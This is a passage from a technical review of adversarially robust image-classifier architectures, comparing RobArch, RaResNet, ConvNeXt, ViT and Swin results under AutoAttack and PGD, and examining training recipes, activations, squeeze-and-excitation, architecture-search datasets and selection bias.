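|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
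| Start from a network trained on clean images | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Add heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| Train for 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |
| Total gain (pp) | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 13.7 |

The recipe added between 11.5 and 13.7 points, while the best and worst architectures differed by 8.3 points at the third stage and by less than six at every other stage. The gain from each part of the recipe depends on the order in which the parts are applied. Heavy augmentation added 4.9 points to a ConvNeXt-T that already classified clean images, but training failed when the group tried it on a ConvNeXt with random weights. For ViT-S, it made almost no difference at 50 epochs.

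Better training recipes shrank some differences between architectures and widened others. ConvNeXt-T's lead over ViT-S fell from 5.3 points with the weakest recipe to 4.6 with the strongest, and from 3.2 to 1.4 when both models had convolutional stems. The convolutional stem improved ViT-S by 2.6 points with the weakest recipe and 4.1 with the strongest. A strong recipe therefore may not shrink RobArch's gain on ImageNet as much as strong recipes shrank the gains of the CIFAR-10 families.

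Scores from different groups confirm how much the training recipe matters. Peng's comparison table included Swin-B, a larger Swin with 88 million parameters, at 38.61%, well below the much smaller RobArch-S. Singh's table lists two other Swin-Bs, at 48.10% and 56.16%. All three have the same architecture, but the best and worst differ by 17.55 points. RobArch's large lead over Swin-B in January 2023 was therefore over a poorly trained network.

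The Swin-B with 56.16% came from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They evaluated 55 ImageNet models and tested how augmentation, regularisation, weight averaging and pre-training affect adversarial training. Most of the methods that helped did so by preventing overfitting.

### RobArch beside the new models

The next table uses AutoAttack scores from Singh's table to compare models of similar size. The sixth column gives the number of times the network processed each image during adversarial training, calculated with the formula above.

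| Network | Trained by | Parameters | FLOPs | Convolutional stem added | Passes per image | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 26 million | 4.8 billion | No | 220 | 41.78% |
| RobArch-S | Peng and colleagues | 26 million | 6.3 billion | – | 440 | 44.12% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti and colleagues | 29 million | 4.5 billion | No | 220 | 44.40% |
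| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | 23 million | 5.0 billion | Yes | 900 | 48.08% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 29 million | 4.5 billion | No | 900 | 48.60% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 29 million | 4.6 billion | Yes | 1,200 | 50.16% |
| XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 104 million | 19.0 billion | No | 220 | 47.60% |
| RobArch-L | Peng and colleagues | 104 million | 25.7 billion | – | 400 | 48.92% |
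| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | 87 million | 17.6 billion | No | 150 | 50.02% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Singh and colleagues | 89 million | 15.4 billion | No | 150 | 54.34% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Liu and colleagues | 89 million | 15.4 billion | No | 1,200 | 55.82% |
| Swin-B | Liu and colleagues | 88 million | 15.5 billion | No | 1,200 | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Singh and colleagues | 89 million | 16.0 billion | Yes | 1,000 | 56.28% |

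The best small ConvNeXt is 6.04 points more robust than RobArch-S and 1.24 points more robust than RobArch-L, which has 3.6 times as many parameters. Among the large models, the best ConvNeXt is 7.36 points more robust than RobArch-L and uses less computation per image.

Longer training explains only part of this. ConvNeXt-B beat RobArch-L by 5.42 points after 150 adversarial passes, compared with RobArch-L's 400. At the smaller size, a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 46.4% after 100 passes, already 2.3 points above RobArch-S. These counts exclude the ordinary training that came first, which takes much less compute per epoch because it involves no attack. The initial training on clean images and the heavy augmentation probably matter more than the number of adversarial passes.

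It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from architecture, because neither group used its own recipe to train a RobArch model. Peng's group expected a better recipe to improve RobArch further. ConvNeXt-T gained 4.2 points in going from Debenedetti's recipe to Singh's 300-epoch one. If RobArch-S gained as much from Singh's recipe, it would reach about 48.3%, close to ConvNeXt-T's 48.6%. That is only a guess, since RobArch-S was already trained with a three-step attack and a different architecture may respond differently.

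ConvNeXt's success also limits what one can conclude from Peng's component tests. It uses inverted bottlenecks, a single activation in each block and a patchify stem, all of which did worse than the alternatives in tests on ResNet-50. But it also has larger kernels and a separate filter for each channel, so its success doesn't show that any one of the first three features is harmless. Singh's group tested the stem separately and found that, at the largest size, a convolutional stem added only 0.04 points after 50 epochs.

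Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and they credit Swin's combination of attention with stages of decreasing resolution. The results for the large models don't support such a broad conclusion. Their Swin-B leads their ConvNeXt-B by just 0.34 points. In Singh's experiments, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.48 points when both had convolutional stems and were trained for 250 epochs with a two-step attack.

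### A better-trained ResNet

The fairest test of RobArch's nine-point gain would be to train both RobArch-S and ResNet-50 with a modern recipe. Singh's group trained neither, but a few results from other groups show how robust a plain or slightly modified ResNet can become.

Replacing ReLU with GELU and changing the training recipe barely helped. In Peng's table, a ResNet-50 with both changes scored 35.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for the usual baseline. However, it was trained against a one-step attack, so the result doesn't show what a stronger recipe could do.

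A ResNet-50 with SiLU did better, reaching 43.00% under ten-step PGD and 69.70% clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy was close to that of RobArch-S (70.17%), and it narrowed the gap with RobArch-S under this attack from 8.53 points to 5.19. Most of that improvement probably comes from SiLU, which had added 3.64 points to ResNet-50 in the Fast-AT experiments. That would make the remaining gap of about five points a rough estimate of what the rest of the RobArch design adds.

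For the next size, Singh's table includes another group's ResNet-101, which scored 41.02% after 90 epochs with a three-step attack. RobArch-M leads it by 5.24 points, compared with 6.48 points over Peng's own baseline. RobArch's advantage is smaller against these ResNets, but it remains. None of them had the combination of initial training on clean images, heavy augmentation and long adversarial training that helped ConvNeXt so much.

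### RobArch's place in the rankings

RobArch-L held a leaderboard record, but Singh and colleagues describe it as the second most robust ImageNet model before their own, behind a ViT-B that scored 53.50% and whose weights were not publicly available. Of the 36 trained models in their 2023 comparison, fourteen scored higher than RobArch-L. RaWRN-101-2 is almost certainly the same network as RobArch-L, so it has the same position.

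Small changes in testing can also affect such rankings. When Singh's group tested its best two-step ConvNeXt-B at 256×256 pixels instead of the 224×224 used in training, the model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. This 1.2-point gain required no further training and is nearly as large as RobArch-L's lead over the largest XCiT. Liu and colleagues report more than 60% for Swin at the same perturbation limit. Since their Swin-B scored 56.16% under AutoAttack, the higher figure is probably for a larger Swin or a weaker attack. All these ImageNet results date from 2023, so they show that RobArch has lost the lead but not which model holds it in 2026.

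The largest RaWRN kept a higher place on CIFAR-10. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks RaWRN-70-16 fourth with 71.07%, in a version of its public model list whose newest entries date from 2024. The two plain networks from the scaling-law study are first and third, and WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse is second with 73.10%.

That score is well below the 75.28% that Amini and colleagues reported for MeanSparse, and below the 73.71% of WRN-94-16 without it. Adding MeanSparse to RaWRN-70-16 also lowers its listed accuracy, to 68.94%. Croce and colleagues accept results from AutoAttack and from attacks designed for a particular defence, and an attack designed for MeanSparse would explain the lower scores. The apparent record of 75.28% was therefore probably an overestimate.

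## Do the design rules hold on other data, in other searches and under other attacks?

RaResNet-50, the redesigned ResNet-50, was nine points more accurate than the original under AutoAttack on ImageNet, but only one or two points more accurate on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues trained both networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three losses. The attack's perturbation limit was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR.

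| Dataset | Training | ResNet-50 | RaResNet-50 | Gain (pp) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Standard-AT | 34.96% | 44.14% | 9.18 | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard-AT | 49.97% | 50.94% | 0.97 | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.91% | 51.23% | 1.32 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 47.17% | 49.19% | 2.02 | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard-AT | 23.78% | 24.99% | 1.21 | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 25.05% | 25.83% | 0.78 | 1.0% |
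| CIFAR-100 | MART | 25.35% | 26.97% | 1.62 | 2.2% |

The new stem probably matters less on CIFAR, where the images need little downsampling. But it added only about one point in the ImageNet roadmap, so it can't explain most of the drop.

The CIFAR gains are small but consistent. Peng's group made 27 comparisons between plain and redesigned networks on the two CIFAR datasets, across all network sizes and training methods. The redesigned network was more accurate under AutoAttack in every comparison, by 0.21 to 3.51 points. If the redesign had no effect, we would expect the redesigned network to lose about half of them.

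The redesigned CIFAR networks follow the small-last-stage rule to different degrees. By a hand count from the depths and widths in the supplement to *Robust Principles*, the last stage holds 31% of block weights in RaWRN-22-10, 38% in RaWRN-28-10, 45% in RaWRN-34-12 and 51% in RaWRN-70-16, compared with 76% in a plain wide network. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gains at these four sizes were 2.92, 3.51, 2.43 and 1.94 points. The two networks with the largest last-stage shares gained least, which fits the rule, but they are also the two largest networks.

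### Smooth activations depend on the recipe

According to Huang, Lu and colleagues, *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) first showed, on ImageNet, that smooth activations improve adversarial training. Pang's group later found the same for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Huang's group suspected that the benefit depended on training settings that earlier studies had kept fixed, especially weight decay.

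To test this, they compared ReLU with three smooth activations, SiLU, GELU and Softplus, on three datasets and at several network sizes. They tried three weight decay values for each activation and used the best one in the comparison. The smooth activations generally worked better with stronger weight decay. They also needed the learned scales and offsets of batch normalisation to be exempt from weight decay.

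Neither Huang's nor Peng's group explains why the exemption matters, but the formula for SiLU suggests a reason. Weight decay shrinks the scales, and smaller scales shrink the values that enter the activation. For small x,

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) \approx \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{4}$$

As its inputs shrink, SiLU's squared term vanishes faster than its linear term, so SiLU becomes almost linear, and a network with only linear activations can compute only a linear function. ReLU keeps the same bend at zero however small its inputs are.

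In Peng and colleagues' view, the exemption largely settles the conflict. But when Huang's group compared the activations at their best weight-decay settings, ReLU still did better in most combinations of dataset and network size under the baseline recipe. SiLU did better only with the longer recipe. The exemption therefore seems necessary for smooth activations, but not enough to make them better than ReLU.

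Peng's group also reports that smooth activations help on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but only the ImageNet experiments changed the activation by itself. On CIFAR, the group added SiLU together with new depths, a new stem and squeeze-and-excitation, so those results can't isolate its effect. Some of them suggest that SiLU contributed little under TRADES, the loss Huang's group used by default. With TRADES, RaWRN-22-10 and RaWRN-28-10 gained only 0.65 and 0.31 points on CIFAR-10, far less than with ordinary adversarial training. RaResNet-50, however, gained slightly more with TRADES.

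The evidence for SiLU is good on ImageNet, where it added 3.22 points over repeated runs, and reasonable for long training on CIFAR-10. For short training on CIFAR, ReLU may be as good or better.

The conflict is weaker for activations with learnable parameters. Peng and colleagues present them as better than fixed ones on CIFAR and worse on ImageNet, but they also report that earlier CIFAR-10 results were mixed. Dai and colleagues had found that two parametric versions of SiLU beat plain SiLU in WRN-28-10 but did worse than it in ResNet-18.

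On ImageNet, the parametric SiLU with a learnable shift reached 32.22% accuracy under ten-step PGD, below plain SiLU's 34.07%. The simpler parametric SiLU came close to plain SiLU. Its clean accuracy was lower (56.38% vs. 58.19%), but it kept a slightly larger share of its correct predictions under attack. A parametric ReLU did about as well as ReLU. The choice of network seems to matter as much here as the choice of dataset.

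### Squeeze-and-excitation with and without a shortcut

Peng's sweep showed that the reduction ratio alone doesn't explain why squeeze-and-excitation helped Peng's group but hurt Huang's. The module's position in the block doesn't explain it either, because Huang's group also tried putting the module after the 3×3 convolution, as Peng's group does. The next table covers large bottleneck networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

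| Module | Reduction ratio | Parameters | PGD-20 | CW-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 265 million | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| Standard | 16 | 296 million | 56.87% | 54.52% |
| After the 3×3 convolution | 16 | 273 million | 57.10% | 54.77% |
| With a shortcut around it | 16 | 296 million | 57.86% | 55.95% |
| With a shortcut around it | 32 | 281 million | 57.98% | 55.54% |
| With a shortcut around it | 64 | 273 million | 57.77% | 56.05% |

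The standard module lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.62 points, and moving it to Peng's position reduced the drop to 0.39. In Peng's sweep, the module at the same ratio raised accuracy under the same attack by 0.40 points. These effects are small, and random variation could account for part of each. Model size may also contribute to the difference, since Peng's group used a WRN-22-10 with about a tenth as many parameters.

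The shortcut has a simple effect on the arithmetic. A standard module multiplies each channel x by a number s between 0 and 1, so it can almost silence a channel. With the shortcut, the output is

$$x + s\,x = (1+s)\,x$$

and the multiplier lies between 1 and 2. The module can still emphasise some channels over others, but only by a factor of two. This agrees with the explanation that Huang's group proposes, which is that the standard module suppresses or amplifies channels too strongly.

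The shortcut may also make a high reduction ratio less likely to hurt robustness. At a ratio of 64, the module with a shortcut improved robustness under both attacks, while the module without one in Peng's sweep lost 1.21 points under PGD-20. Peng and colleagues call the shortcut unnecessary, but their sweep included only modules without it. A low ratio without a shortcut and a high ratio with one both worked in separate experiments, but neither group compared them directly.

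On CIFAR-10, as on ImageNet, the plain module mainly improved classification. At a ratio of 2, it raised the clean accuracy of WRN-22-10 by 3.13 points and its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.76 points. The share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack fell slightly, from 57.7% to 56.5%.

### What thousands of searched cells can test

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, published a dataset of adversarially trained networks for researchers who develop architecture searches. Every network repeats a small cell inside the same outer structure. The cell has six connections, and each can be a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a shortcut or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are structurally different.

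The group trained each of these architectures three times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 120-class version of ImageNet with 16×16-pixel images. Training used seven-step PGD for 50 passes over the data, and the whole project took about 107,000 GPU-hours.

Since the outer structure never changes, the dataset can't test the rules favoring a small last stage and deep, narrow networks. The study's theory doesn't settle them either. It covers the choice of activations, shortcuts and filter sizes, but its fully connected networks have the same width in every hidden layer.

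The dataset is more useful for judging blocks. The ten most robust cells on CIFAR-10 had 3×3 convolutions on most connections and a shortcut on one, which supports using residual connections. The prevalence of 3×3 convolutions is harder to interpret because the cells weren't matched for size, and a 3×3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1×1 convolution. The best cells may have been among the largest.

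Architectures also ranked in a similar order on all three datasets. This supports searching on a small dataset and using the result on a larger one, although ImageNet at 16×16 pixels is very different from ImageNet at 224×224. A ranking can carry over even when the size of a gain doesn't, as with RaResNet-50.

The most informative result concerns ordinary classification. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, 2023) had already tested the same cells after training them without any attack. Wu, Liu and colleagues compared the two sets of rankings on CIFAR-10. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures rank the architectures in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

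| Measure | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under a single-step attack after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |

An architecture that classifies clean images well after ordinary training is very likely to do well in adversarial training too. Searching by robustness brought little extra benefit. Networks chosen by a local search guided by clean accuracy averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The same search guided by PGD accuracy reached 48.1%, and the best cell in the dataset has 48.2%.

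This fits the ImageNet results, where RegNet, a family designed for ordinary classification, came close to RobArch. Much of what makes an architecture robust may just make it a good classifier. But the correlations are high partly because the worst cells are so bad: accuracy under a single-step attack ranged from about 40% to 70%. Clean and robust rankings agree less well among the best cells, which are the ones a designer would choose from.

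### Can an architecture be robust without adversarial training?

*NERO-Net* (2026), which uses an evolutionary search to design robust networks, objects that earlier work on robust architectures often relied on adversarial training, making the architecture's contribution hard to isolate. This objection is weaker when one group trains both networks being compared in the same way, because then only the architecture differs.

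An architecture's resistance to PGD after ordinary training is a poor guide to its resistance after adversarial training (the correlation is 0.382), so leaving out adversarial training wouldn't solve the problem for anyone who intends to use it. PGD at 8/255 defeats most ordinarily trained networks almost completely, so their ranking probably depends on small differences between very low scores.

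Huang, Wang and colleagues mention another study, which found that among networks without adversarial training, searched architectures were more robust than hand-designed ones on small datasets and simple tasks, but less robust on larger datasets and harder tasks. They also argue that searches over cells ignored depth and width, which they consider more important for robustness.

*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) tries to combine the two approaches. It starts from the 2021 finding that the effects of depth and width vary with position in the network, and conjectures that the effects of cells do too. Its search therefore places different cells at different positions. This extends the idea behind the small-last-stage rule but doesn't test the rule.

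The design rules don't necessarily conflict with the findings of AdvRush, the search that favours a smoothly changing loss. According to Huang, Lu and colleagues, Mok and colleagues claimed in that work that depth and width have no clear relationship with robustness. If this refers to total depth and width, it is compatible with the rules, which concern how to divide those totals among the stages. Huang's group also found no substantial correlation between the totals and robustness.

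AdvRush, whose cell came from an automated search, also remained competitive with the Ra networks on CIFAR-10. In Peng's comparison of networks trained with TRADES, AdvRush reached 52.08% accuracy under AutoAttack with 33 million parameters. RaWRN-22-10 reached 51.71% with 27 million, and RaWRN-28-10 reached 52.10% with 37 million. The Ra design rules gave large gains over ResNets on ImageNet, but here they gave little or no advantage over AdvRush.

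### Other limits and other kinds of perturbation

Peng and colleagues tested their finished ImageNet models under 100-step PGD at three perturbation limits, and the gains over plain networks held at all three. Testing several limits matters because a network tuned to one could fail at others.

| Redesigned network and its baseline | Gain on clean images (pp) | Gain at 2/255 (pp) | Gain at 4/255 (pp) | Gain at 8/255 (pp) |
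|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaResNet-50 and ResNet-50 | 6.30 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 5.94 |
| RaResNet-101 and ResNet-101 | 4.82 | 5.63 | 6.13 | 4.70 |
| RaWRN-101-2 and WideResNet101-2 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.76 | 5.36 |

At 8/255, RaResNet-50 kept 31% of its correct predictions under attack, compared with 25% for ResNet-50. Better accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't fully explain RaResNet-50's advantage at this larger limit.

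The effects of individual components vary more between limits. In the repeated roadmap, the new depths added 3.09, 3.28 and 2.65 points at the three limits, and SiLU added 2.52, 3.22 and 2.54. Squeeze-and-excitation added 2.36 points at 2/255 but only 0.58 at 8/255, as one would expect from a module that mostly helps with classification. Narrowing the stem of ResNet-50 to 32 channels lost 0.86 points at 4/255 but gained 0.63 at 8/255. A component chosen at one limit may therefore be the wrong choice at another.

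Huang, Lu and colleagues tested several attacks, all at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Under CW-40, the RobustResNets beat plain networks at all four sizes with all three losses, by between 1.5 and 7.3 points. A poor training result for the baseline probably inflated the largest gain. That baseline, WRN-70-16 with ordinary adversarial training, scored 50.52%, 2.43 points below the plain network with half as many parameters.

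All these attacks limit the max-norm. An L2 attack instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If these range from 0 to 1 and the L2 limit is 0.5, the attacker could change one value by half its range, about 16 times as much as a max-norm limit of 8/255 allows. Spread evenly over the image, the same budget would change each value by only 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255. A network that resists small changes across the whole image may therefore still be fooled by large changes to a few values.

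Neither *Robust Principles* nor the RobustResNet study tests L2 attacks, common corruptions (such as noise, blur and fog) or downstream tasks, in which a trained network serves as the starting point for a different problem. Their results can't show whether the gains carry over to these.

There is some reason to doubt that a design chosen for max-norm attacks will also be the best against corruptions such as blur or fog. In the dataset from Jung and colleagues, an architecture's rank under one type of corruption mostly did not predict its rank under another. Those networks had only ordinary training, so the pattern might differ after adversarial training.

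### The best of many networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained over 1,200 networks. When one network is picked from many for its high score, that score usually reflects some luck as well as a good design, so the network's advantage looks larger than it is.

The size of this effect depends on how much the designs really differ. Let σ be the standard deviation of a score between repeated runs of the same design, and τ the standard deviation of the designs' true accuracies. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by an average of

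$$c_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

where c_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is about 2.6 for the 125 networks of the 2021 search, 2.9 for the 343 depth settings of the RobustResNet search and 3.3 for 1,200 networks. If all designs are equally good, τ is zero and the excess is simply c_N × σ.

Huang, Lu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.29 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which serve as estimates of σ. These are for the rival networks, because the study's main comparison gives none for the RobustResNets. The 2020 study of network width by Wu, Chen and colleagues reports spreads of up to 0.8 points, and that upper figure serves as a pessimistic value of σ. The value of 1.5 points for τ is a rough guess based on the 2021 search, in which networks of about the same size differed by up to six points. The table applies these values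 to the best of 343 networks, with one run each.

| Standard deviation between runs | Average excess if all designs are equally good (pp) | Average excess if true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 2.34 | 1.10 |

Given the deviations Huang's group reports, luck probably adds less than 0.2 points to the score of the best depth setting. The group also reduced the problem by averaging the stage ratios of many top networks instead of copying the best one, and it trained the final networks three times. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the three-point gain of the RobustResNets. It matters more for choices between nearly equal options, such as reduction ratios or numbers of convolution groups, where τ is small and the first column of excesses applies.

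Repeated training removes only the luck that comes from random seeds. All designs are tested on the same images, and some will happen to suit those images better. If this advantage comes from the architecture, most of it will remain after retraining with new seeds. When exactly one of two equally good networks is right on a share d of n test images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about √(d/n), which is 0.32 percentage points for d = 10% and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

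The usual remedy is to choose designs on one set of images and report results on another. The 2021 search didn't do this. Huang, Lu and colleagues don't mention using a separate set to choose designs, and Peng and colleagues used the full ImageNet validation set both to choose components and to report their gains.

Results on a different dataset can partly replace a held-out set. RobustScaling came from sweeps on CIFAR-10, and the RobustResNets also beat plain networks of equal computation on CIFAR-100. Peng's group chose its components on ImageNet, so its 27 wins on the CIFAR datasets can't come from picking designs that happened to suit the CIFAR test images. Selection also can't explain why the gain for ResNet-50 was so much larger on ImageNet. Repeated ImageNet runs had standard deviations of only 0.08 to 0.31 points at a limit of 4/255, far too small to turn a gain of one or two points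 into one of nine.
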